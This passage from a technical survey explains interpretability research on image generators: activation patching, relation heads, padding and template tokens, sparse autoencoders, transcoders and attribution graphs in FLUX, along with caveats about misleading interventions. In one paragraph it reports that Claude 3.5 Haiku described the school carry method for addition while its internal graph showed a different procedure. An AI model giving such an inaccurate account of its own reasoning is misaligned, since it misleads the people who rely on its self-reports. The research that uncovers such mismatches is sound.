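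Staniszewski and colleagues used patching to find the layers that determine which word appears on a sign. They took a prompt such as 'A sign that says "summer"' and replaced the text keys and values in one attention layer with those from a run where the prompt said "spring" instead. Only 3 of 70 layers in SDXL, 1 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and 1 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 had a strong effect. In DeepFloyd IF, patching this layer raised the match between the lettering and the new word from 0.24 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect, and lowered the match with the old word from 0.55 to 0.26. When the second prompt also described a different scene, the picture kept the original scene, so these layers seem to pass on little besides the wording.

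The experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues shows only where in the network the choice of word affects the image. Drawing legible letters may still depend on much of the rest of the network, so their conclusion that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in a picture is too strong.

### One head for the place and another for the shape

Wang and colleagues found that their small generators with random word vectors and those with T5 both learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belongs to which shape, and finally the spatial relation.

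The researchers had over 10 million attention maps to search, so they averaged them by category, for example over all image positions in the first shape and all words for a relation. In the largest generator with random word vectors, one head in layer 2 stood out. This relation head compares each image position with the relation word. For "above", the scores are highest at the top of the canvas and fall steadily towards the bottom. The head is active from the first denoising step, when the latent is still pure noise, so it cannot be responding to anything already drawn.

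In a simplified version, each image position has coordinates (x, y), running from −1 at the left and bottom to 1 at the right and top. The word "above" has the vector (0, 1) and "right" has (1, 0). Attention multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives each position a score of y for "above" and x for "right". The score for "above and to the right of" is the sum x + y, which is highest in the top right corner. The real head's map for "below and to the right of" is also the sum of its maps for the separate words.

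The relation head then writes a tag meaning roughly "the first shape goes here" into the positions with high scores. A second head, the object head in layer 4, is most active from step 4 to step 8. At the tagged positions, it attends to the word "square" and brings in the information needed to draw one. To check that the object head uses the tag, Wang and colleagues gave it position signals with no picture, plus the relation head's output. It attended to "square" in the tagged region. Without the relation head's output, its attention showed no clear pattern.

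Blocking the relation head's attention to relation words cut relational accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the object head's attention to shape words cut accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads had little effect, which is good evidence that these two do what the maps suggest. But 33% is still above the 12.5% or so expected from guessing among eight relations, so the generator must have some other way of placing shapes. Several weaker heads also connect the second shape to the relation word, and they may account for some of the remaining accuracy. Similar relation heads appeared in three of the four model sizes. The smallest model had none, and its relational accuracy was only about 5%.

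### When one word contains the whole relation

The same search found no clear relation head in the generator with T5, so Wang and colleagues blocked attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation word had little effect, while blocking the first shape word reduced relational accuracy by 15%. Blocking the second shape word reduced accuracy by 50% on shapes, on matching colours to shapes, and on relations. T5 mixes the relation into the second shape word's vector, and the generator gets the relation from there.

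To isolate that information, the researchers treated the vector as a sum:

V(second shape word) = V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

They estimated each part from many prompts. The relation accounted for about 12% of the variation in the vectors from T5 and about 21% after the generator's first transformation, so the generator strengthens the relation before using it.

They then edited the vector for "square" in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square". Subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the shapes into the new arrangement without changing their forms or colours. This result comes close to meeting Harding's use condition.

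Small changes to the wording affected the generators very differently. The training captions had the form "square is above circle", sometimes with colours. This table gives relational accuracy for the largest version with each encoder.

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| square above circle | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| square is above the circle | 86% | 50% | 78% |
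| square above the circle | 84% | 40% | 77% |

With T5, the shapes and colours stayed correct in most pictures, but adding "the" to the usual wording moved the first shape left relative to the second by an average of 34 pixels on a 128-pixel-wide canvas. The shapes moved because the extra word, though it doesn't change the layout being described, alters T5's vector for the second shape, partly along the directions the generator uses to set spatial relations.

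Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to reading the object and the relation from a single vector. But the generator that uses CLIP also relies mainly on the second shape word, and the filler word does not harm it. Combining information in one vector is apparently not enough to make a generator fragile. The difference may be how much each encoder's vectors shift when the wording changes.

Neither circuit clearly reappears in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator that Wang and colleagues tested with 30 pairs of objects. Its accuracy was more than trivial on only 8 pairs. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, although the nouns also contained spatial information. One prompt is not enough to establish how the model handles relations in general.

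### Removing context from the text embedding

Spingarn and colleagues intervened on the whole text embedding. Their most thorough version replaces each token's vector with that token's average over unrelated sentences, regardless of its position. This removes word order and can also make words built from the same tokens, such as "housework" and "workhouse", indistinguishable. A second version averages only over sentences in which the tokens form the same word. The third, which gave the results described earlier, also requires the word to be in the same position.

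An AI judge compared each picture with one made from the full embedding, and could say that neither was clearly better. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the picture from the third version was no worse, followed by the percentage in which the picture from the full embedding was no worse.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
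| DrawBench, a set of demanding prompts | 62.7 / 72.3 | 55.9 / 79.0 | 54.0 / 85.2 |
| GenEval, on objects, colours, counts and positions | 68.6 / 73.5 | 73.7 / 81.7 | 66.9 / 96.9 |
| Captions of ordinary photographs | 70.5 / 77.7 | 64.9 / 82.2 | 66.5 / 91.1 |

Spingarn and colleagues summarise the first numbers as at least 65% on most benchmarks and models, and the second as typically 70% to 90%. This summary does not show that the stripped embeddings stayed below 65% with every generator on DrawBench. In a small study, human raters saw no significant difference for 63% of DrawBench prompts and 60% of GenEval prompts.

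Counting ties as successes is also a problem, because the judge had instructions to report no difference when both pictures were poor. Even with the full embedding, Stable Diffusion 3 got only 28% of GenEval's positions right, so the stripped embedding could often tie by failing too. GenEval's own scoring avoids this by checking each picture separately. Removing context lowered Stable Diffusion 3's overall score from 66.0 to 63.9 and left FLUX.1's almost unchanged, from 70.4 to 70.7. FLUX.2, which scored highest with full embeddings, lost the most, falling from 82.3 to 71.3. Its score for drawing two objects fell from 92.7 to 58.9, and its score for giving objects the right colours fell from 66.8 to 49.5.

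Requests for written text also often failed. On these prompts, the stripped embeddings were no worse in only 24% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the generator. T5 and the other encoders produce a different vector for a word when it is in quotation marks, which signals that the generator should write the word instead of drawing what it names. Averaging removes this signal. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the stripped embeddings were no worse in 41.5% to 57% of comparisons.

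Older U-Net generators failed almost completely with the stripped embeddings, which were no worse in only 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend on the encoder to work out sentence structure, while diffusion transformers can do this themselves. But U-Nets should still handle many simple prompts without sentence structure, since a generator needs little context to draw a red car. The pictures did not follow the prompts at all, which suggests that the averaged vectors also disrupted these models in some other way. One possible cause is CLIP's end-of-text marker, which normally gathers information from the whole prompt.

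A second comparison is fairer because both networks used the same T5 encoder. Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a diffusion transformer of similar size on 10,000 pictures of coloured shapes. Without context, the transformer's pictures were no worse in 68% of comparisons and the U-Net's in 26%. This is evidence of a real difference between the designs. However, the only relations were "left of" and "right of", so a generator that had lost the relation would still place the shapes correctly about half the time. Even with a score of 68%, the transformer could therefore still depend partly on context, as Wang and colleagues' T5 generator does.

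### Whether the encoder or the image model does the linguistic work

Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model does most of the interpretation of a sentence. The probing study by Braunstein and colleagues, described earlier, concludes that CLIP supplies the meaning and diffusion only turns it into a picture. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups mean different things by linguistic work.

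Braunstein and colleagues used single nouns as prompts, so there was no sentence to interpret. Spingarn and colleagues removed the influence of other words but kept each word's own vector, which is an average of vectors from the encoder, so their experiment does not test whether the encoder supplies the meaning of "bear". Both results fit a simple division in which the encoder provides word meanings and the image model combines them.

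Architecture accounts for some of the remaining difference, since Braunstein and colleagues studied a U-Net with CLIP. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the generator keeps updating the text vectors, so information can pass between words there even if the encoder kept them separate. But a generator can also learn to combine words without updating their vectors. Wang and colleagues' generators use ordinary cross-attention, which leaves the text vectors unchanged, and the version with random vectors still learned to combine "above" with the right shapes.

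That version also had to learn the meanings of its words, but there were only a few. A general-purpose generator has to handle many thousands, and a trained encoder does much of that work for it. Small models therefore show what an image network can learn to do, but not what a large one does with a good encoder. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the generator learned to combine the words itself when the encoder had not done so, and otherwise used the encoder's combined result.

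This evidence suggests that a trained encoder normally supplies the word meanings, while either the encoder or the generator can work out relations. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 can usually work without the encoder's sentence context, but FLUX.2's drop in performance without it suggests that FLUX.2 uses it considerably. A direct test would be to give a generator word vectors for "above" and sentence context for "below", and check which relation appears in the picture.

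### Text positions that carry more than the prompt

Text encoders usually produce a fixed number of vectors. Short prompts leave many positions unused, and the program fills these with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests whether six image generators use these tokens. The researchers replaced the vectors for either the words or the padding with vectors from a padding-only prompt, and generated 5,000 pictures for each condition.

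Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL effectively ignored the padding. In two other generators, the text encoders were trained or adapted along with the image network and learned to put information about the prompt into the padding. In one of these, LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone produced images that matched the prompt better than the words alone did.

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the encoders put almost nothing useful into the padding, but the generator could write information there during denoising. To detect this, the researchers had to replace vectors before every attention block at every step. On a measure of how well FLUX's pictures matched the prompt, the full embedding and the words alone both scored 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the padding alone and 0.10 for an empty prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a cosy-looking picture that did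 not match the prompt well. FLUX therefore stores some visual information in the padding, but its pictures scored the same without it.

Generators that use a language model as their encoder wrap the prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied the five template tokens that follow the prompt in Qwen-Image, an open generator. With short prompts averaging eight tokens, 76% of the attention from image positions to text went to these five tokens.

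The template tokens' vectors contain little information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture almost unchanged. To see what happens later, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-Image for a single denoising step and cut off some of the template tokens' attention. The picture still showed the apple named in the prompt when these tokens could not attend to the prompt. The apple disappeared when they could not attend to the image positions in the first two blocks, but cutting off that attention in the first block alone had little effect. Li and colleagues infer that the image positions take in "apple" from the prompt in the first block, and that the template tokens copy it from the image positions in the second and make it available to later layers.

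They also transferred parts of the computation from a run for "A banana" into one for "An apple". When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, transferring about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt did not produce a banana and instead moved the picture towards a generic portrait.

These results show that attention to a word is a poor guide to where the generator stores the word's meaning. They are weaker evidence that the template tokens store it. Heads that don't attend to the prompt may attend to the template, but they may also attend to other image positions, in which case transferring their outputs could copy the banana directly. Blocking the template tokens' attention is a more specific test, but it may have put those tokens into an abnormal state that disrupts whatever uses them. Copying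 only the template tokens' activations from the banana run would be a more direct test. The main causal experiments also used only one pair of fruits and one denoising step, whereas generators normally take several steps.

Another experiment removed 288 of Qwen-Image's attention heads for the last 80% of denoising steps. Removing the heads that attended most to the prompt lowered the GenEval score from 76.1 to 75.5, while removing those that attended most to the template lowered it to 69.6, so the template heads matter more late in generation. Removing 288 random heads lowered the score to 51.3, so other heads, probably including those that connect parts of the image, matter more than either group.

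Text positions can also carry information that was never in the text. FLUX.2 can edit a reference picture according to a written instruction, and it processes the instruction, the reference and the new picture together. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) studied how the reference influences the result. Their instructions never named the property under study. For instance, an instruction could ask for a car "in this color", with the colour shown only in the reference.

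In one experiment, Ge and colleagues copied the text activations from the middle of an editing run into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference image. An AI judge found the reference's colour in 100% of the resulting pictures and its style in 91.8%, but never a person's identity. When the original run added a podium to a picture of an auditorium, the new run drew an auditorium with a podium, even though the instruction had not mentioned an auditorium. According to the project page, copying only the activations for the padding tokens still produced the auditorium, while copying only those for the instruction's words did not.

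This shows what the text activations contain, but not whether FLUX.2 uses it. Ge and colleagues therefore blocked attention to the reference from either the text positions or the new picture. Colour and style were much more likely to disappear from the result when the text positions were blocked, while the reverse was true for a person's identity. They also ran two edits with the same instruction, one with a green reference and one with a yellow reference. When they copied the text activations from the green run into the yellow one, FLUX.2 drew a green car, even though the reference was still yellow. The two runs started from different noise, so shared noise cannot explain the match.

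These tests agree, which is strong evidence that colour and style pass through the text positions. The text positions seem to carry roughly what a short description could convey, while the details of a face go directly from the reference to the new picture. The text positions can take in new information after the encoder has finished, which also helps to explain how a generator could interpret a sentence from vectors without context.

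### How interventions can mislead

An edit can put a network into a state that it never enters on its own. Suppose a head's output is always between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero removes its information but also gives later layers a value they have never received, which may itself change the picture. Using the average, 5, reduces this problem. Copying a value from another run also helps, although its combination with the rest of the current run may still be unusual. The edit with three times the vector for "lower right" probably goes beyond what any normal prompt produces. It shows that the vector can move the shapes, but is weaker evidence of how far it moves them at its usual strength.

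A less obvious problem arises when researchers patch only one direction in an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and three numbers are enough to illustrate it. Let x be 1 for "above" and −1 for "below". The activation is (x, 0, x), and later layers calculate

output = 2 × second number + third number

The first number encodes the relation, but later layers don't use it. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both encodes the relation and affects the output. Now suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from the "below" run into the "above" run. Along this direction, the "below" activation differs from the "above" activation by −1 times (1, 1, 0), so the patch changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, the same as for "below".

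The patch has used information from the ignored first number to switch on the second. A researcher who missed this might wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to represent the relation. Patching the numbers separately reveals the mistake, because only the third then changes the output. Checking the edited activation also reveals it, because the second number is never −1 in a normal run.

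In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides' arguments are reasons to test a direction on new cases. The risk of an illusion is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the largest effect. Copying a whole activation, as Ge and colleagues did, avoids this risk. Directions from probes, such as those used to edit the Othello board, carry some risk because a probe can also detect a number that later layers don't use.

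In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues raise a broader objection to causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "relation" and "first shape". If changing a variable and changing the matching activation always have the same effect on the output, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They even found perfect matches for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can select whatever activation produces the required output, so a perfect match doesn't show that the network itself carries out the algorithm.

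The usual remedy is to restrict the map, for the same reason that researchers keep probes simple. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only with some assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), emphasise generalisation and prediction, which a map fitted to known cases may fail to provide. Wang and colleagues' claims meet these standards fairly well because they involve single heads and the addition of one vector, which leave little room for the researchers' method to compute the relation itself. However, such simple maps can miss information that a network uses but encodes in a more complicated way.

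## Splitting activations into features and tracing circuits

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it contains. In SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, the activation at one image position is a list of 1,280 numbers, or neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the activation by studying one neuron at a time.

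### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with 1,280 neurons has room for only 1,280 directions at right angles to each other. If the directions may be slightly less than perpendicular, there is much more room. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, cite a mathematical result that d dimensions can hold at least

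e^(dε²/8)

directions of length 1 if the product of any two is at most ε. With d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

The drawback is interference, because each concept present slightly changes how strongly the others appear to be present. The interference stays small if only a few concepts are present at once, and most pictures contain only a few of the things an image generator can draw. Under this scheme, each neuron contributes to many concepts, which would make single neurons the wrong unit to study.

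### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of amounts s, most of them zero, and its decoder turns s back into an approximation of h:

s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act)

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_pre and b_act to minimise

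‖h′ − h‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in s)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. A count is hard to minimise during training, so researchers penalise the sum of the amounts instead, or keep only the k largest and set the rest to zero.

In this invented example, the activation is (4, 6, 5) and the dictionary has four features, so there are more features than neurons. The encoder multiplies the activation by each feature's direction and subtracts 1.8 (b_pre is zero).

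| Feature | Direction | Product with (4, 6, 5) | Amount after subtracting 1.8 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| round | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| metal | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | 0 |
| fur | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.4 | 0 |

The decoder computes 5.0 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 5.8 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 6.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.36, and with λ = 0.1 the two active features add 0.2, for a loss of 0.56. The second neuron contributes to all four features, so its value of 6 would be hard to interpret by itself.

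### Features in image generators

Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on four of the 11 blocks through which text enters SDXL Turbo's U-Net. They split what each block adds to the activations into features, using 1.5 million prompts and a dictionary of 5,120 features for each block. Pictures that strongly activated the same feature resembled each other more than pictures that activated the same neuron. In the first of the four blocks, the average similarity was 0.76 for features and 0.65 for neurons, compared with 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt.

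To test whether the features affect the picture, the researchers built an editing benchmark called RIEBench. In one pair of prompts, the first is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the second replaces the bunny with a pig. The generator produces both pictures from the same noise, and another model outlines the animals. In the bunny's run, the researchers then add the features most specific to the pig and subtract those most specific to the bunny. They measure how much the picture changes and how well it matches the pig prompt.

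For a given amount of change, features gave a better match than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit, and also a better match than transferring whole activations. The exception was deleting an object. In one failed deletion, the object moved elsewhere. The autoencoders in this test allowed 160 active features at each position, and many edits transferred many of them together. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the dictionary as a whole than for the claim that each feature stands for one thing.

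The blocks seem to have different roles. Features from one late block dominated edits to colour, material, background and style, and those from another dominated edits to objects. An early block seemed to control composition when the researchers switched its features on by hand, but the benchmark rarely selected them, perhaps because the paired pictures start from the same noise and already have much the same composition. The role of the middle block remained unclear.

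*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studied how features change during the 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of the process. Features at the first step already predicted roughly where objects would appear, with an intersection over union of about 0.26 between the predicted and final outlines.

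They then used features to move ten kinds of object into a chosen quarter of the picture, and to give pictures the look of a cartoon, a painting or a beach. The last column measures how much a style edit changes the look of the picture, where 0 means no change.

| When the edit took place | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style edit successful | Visible change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
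| early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout can be changed early but is largely fixed by the middle, when style can still change. The evidence on layout fits Chen and colleagues' finding that later edits could no longer move an object. However, the early layout edits used ten times the strength setting of the middle ones, which may explain some of the difference. Making the middle edits stronger might not have helped, since they already distorted the pictures. The success rates for style are too generous because an edit counted as successful if the picture's similarity to the concept rose at all. Late edits therefore counted as successful 78% of the time even though they hardly changed the picture.

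Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (*Revelio*, 2025) asked instead what kind of detail each layer contains. They passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and trained an autoencoder on each layer. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A low value should mean that the feature picks out one class.

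For everyday objects and animals, the bottleneck had the lowest value, at 9.4, and a later layer called up_ft1 had 21.3. For breeds of cat and dog, up_ft1 had the lowest, at 8.6, and the bottleneck had 9.5. The difference for breeds is not convincing. The dataset has 37 breeds, and if the labels are simply numbers from 1 to 37, ten random photographs would score about 10. The measure would also treat confusing breeds 1 and 37 as worse than confusing breeds 1 and 2, although the numbering is arbitrary.

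A separate test better supports the conclusion about breeds. A small classifier identified the breed in 88.6% of photographs when trained on up_ft1 and 70.0% when trained on the bottleneck. Breeds are therefore easier to read from the later layer, but this evidence comes from something close to an ordinary probe, not from the features.

### How a feature gets its name

An autoencoder's features come without labels, so to interpret one, researchers usually start with the examples that activate it most. For one block of SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o compare a feature's most activating images with unrelated ones and write a short label, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles".

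A feature's label may be wrong, so Surkov and colleagues tested the labels on new pictures. They took the 100 prompts closest to each label and checked whether the feature became active when SDXL Turbo generated pictures from them. The feature was active somewhere in the picture 60% of the time, compared with 6% for random prompts. This suggests the labels are informative but incomplete, although some failures may have occurred because the generator didn't follow the prompt.

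Steering tests what a feature does to the output. Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt, switched one feature on and switched the block's other features off. The resulting picture matched the feature's label almost as well as the feature's top examples did (0.19 compared with 0.21, and 0.12 for random pictures). This is useful evidence because GPT-4o had not seen the steered pictures when it wrote the labels.

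A third method creates an image that excites the feature as much as possible. The idea comes from image classifiers, where researchers start with an image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise one activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted it to latent diffusion models. Their method adjusts a latent z to maximise

a(α_t z + σ_t ε) − R(z)

where a is the feature's activation and R penalises latents that would decode into noise or unnatural colours. The added noise ε is optional. It gives the network the kind of input it expects at step t, but it did not help consistently.

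The method works as follows:

1. Find the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the most active.
2. Steer the generator with the feature and use the resulting picture as the starting point.
3. Adjust the latent 100 times, then decode it into a picture.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared features from an autoencoder with single neurons from the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The image optimised for one neuron mixed eyes, paws, fur and feathers, and the neuron's top examples included dogs, cats and bears. The images optimised for feature 9984 showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its top examples shared a diagonal arrangement but no common object, and the arrangement would be easy to miss without the optimised image.

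Optimised images can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered image classifiers so that the optimised images showed arbitrary patterns, while the networks still handled ordinary pictures normally. They also found that unaltered classifiers process optimised images differently from natural ones through much of the network. An optimised image may therefore show something that can activate a feature, but not what normally activates it.

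The warning applies to the new method too. The image for feature 9984 raised its activation to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. Every attempt that didn't start from a steered picture ended in noise, so the result depends partly on a picture that the feature had already influenced. The researchers also chose settings by eye. Stronger restrictions turned one feature's image from a muddy texture into cables that matched its top examples. That may have removed an artefact, but choosing by eye also favours images that people can recognise. The interpretation of the diagonal feature is more convincing than it would be from its image alone, because ordinary examples show the same pattern.

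### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in the network, but does not show how features in one layer produce features in the next. In a language model, small networks between these layers transform each vector separately, and each of their neurons can mix many features. A transcoder replaces one of these small networks with a wide, sparse one that predicts the original's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself. A transcoder's features therefore represent steps in the computation, and researchers can calculate how much each contributes to a later feature.

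To do this, they run the model on one prompt and hold its attention weights fixed at the values they had in that run. What remains between the active features is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers:

later feature = constant + Σ (activation of earlier feature × connection weight)

Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the later feature is "red". A feature for "stop sign" has an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A feature for "white" has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.8. Adding a constant of 0.1 gives a total of 0.8, which is positive, so the red feature becomes active even though the prompt contains the word "white". Repeating the calculation for the earlier features gives an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which.

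Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for 36 + 59 contains the two pathways described earlier, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure.

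A plausible reason is that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by whatever method gave correct predictions. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its method as evidence of the method. The graph itself deserves more trust in some cases than in others, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

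### Circuits in FLUX

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1 in *DifFRACT*. They trained 32 transcoders, one for the image part and one for the text part of each of the first 16 blocks, and gave each transcoder the denoising step as an extra input. At a given sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders or slightly better.

For 20 image features, the researchers built a graph at each of the four steps of a fast version of FLUX.1. The text part's share of influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. The shift was similar in another version of FLUX.1 but smaller in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where text still had about a third of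 the influence at the end.

The stop sign example comes from Mazur and colleagues' study of colour. When asked for a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, FLUX.1 often draws it in the usual red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three text features from its graph. To test whether any three text features would work as well, they also selected them in other ways. An annotator who did not know which edit had produced each picture judged 240 pictures per method.

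| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| with three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| with three that are often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| with three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects. However, the edit still destroyed the object every time for a blue strawberry, presumably because red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

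Other experiments found features that affect a concept without responding to its name. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph included features for "batter" and "glove". In 87.5% of pictures, suppressing these left an object of the same shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat. Suppressing the features for the bat itself did this in only 27.1% of pictures, and more often replaced or removed the object. Looking only at features that respond to the word "bat" would have missed the "batter" and "glove" features.

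"Suppressing" understates these edits. In the colour experiment, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, which reverses its sign and makes it 80 times as large. That is far outside the normal range, so comparing sets of features edited at the same strength is more informative than measuring the size of any one effect.

Each graph also explains only one feature at one image position and one step. The method takes attention weights as given, so it would not explain why the relation head in Wang and colleagues' placement circuit attends to the top of the canvas for "above". The graphs are better suited to studying how concepts affect each other than what determines a generator's attention weights.

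### How much a feature dictionary proves

The most troubling objection is that autoencoders find features with good labels even in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from its top examples, then judged which marked words in a set of passages fitted the description. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks. When the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

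The likely reason is that a random network still passes on which word it received. A feature that responds only to "table" is easy to describe, but training did not create it. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "table" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words scores 2. In trained networks the score rose in later layers, but in random ones it did not. This supports their own reading, which is that the labels' scores are a poor test, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Features from image generators need the same kind of check, which Chen and colleagues' depth probes passed.

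Another objection is that the dictionary leaves out part of the activations. With ten active features per position, Surkov and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for 59% to 74% of the variation in the activations, depending on the block. Those of Tinaz and colleagues accounted for 36% to 78%, depending on the block, the step and the settings. The rest may be noise, but it may also contain information that the generator uses, so both groups edited the original activations instead of substituting the reconstruction. Mazur and colleagues include the missing part in their graphs as separate error terms, which show its influence but do not explain it. For image features, named features carried 46% of the influence in a simplified graph and error terms carried 30%.

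Dictionaries also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries had about 131,000 features each and shared only about 30% of them. The earlier example shows how this can happen. A dictionary with a single "red ball" feature pointing exactly along (4, 6, 5) would reproduce the activation without error and have a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.56 for "red" and "round". If red balls are common in the data, training may favour the combined feature even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

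Paulo and Belrose respond to their result by treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, rather than as the only correct list of what a model represents. An intervention can still show what changing a particular direction does, even if another training run would not have found that direction. But counting the features in a dictionary doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

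Finally, a feature's name depends on the method used to assign it. Tinaz and colleagues criticise language models' labels as sensitive to the wording of the instructions, and use image-recognition models instead. Their method names a feature after the objects it overlaps with, so a feature for roundness could be labelled "plate" and "ball". Some of their features respond only to a corner or edge of the picture, whatever is there, so no object name would fit them.

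Blind judging, as in Mazur and colleagues' study, reduces bias in deciding whether an edit worked. For five of their experiments, three annotators judged the pictures separately and agreed well. The researchers still chose which cases to test, after looking through about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They report keeping a graph because it suggested a testable explanation, not because the later edit succeeded. The named circuits therefore show what the method can find, but not how often a randomly chosen feature would lead to a circuit.

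## Translating internal states into words

A feature's label describes one direction in activation space in a few words. Other methods pass a whole activation to a language model, which turns it into sentences or answers questions about it.

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a training-free version that uses activation patching. The researcher copies one activation from an ordinary run and uses it to replace the activation at "x" in a run with a target prompt, such as "The topic of x is". The model's continuation serves as a description of the copied activation. Some earlier methods are special cases. The logit lens, for instance, feeds an activation from a middle layer directly into the model's last step, which converts it into scores for tokens.

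The weakness is that nobody trained the model to receive activations in this way. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried the method on scientific papers with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the target prompt asked for the document's topic, the model's output was that the document was empty. A prompt that began like an abstract worked better, but the outputs reflected the paper only weakly, and 100 of 500 degenerated into repetition.

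### Training a model to read activations

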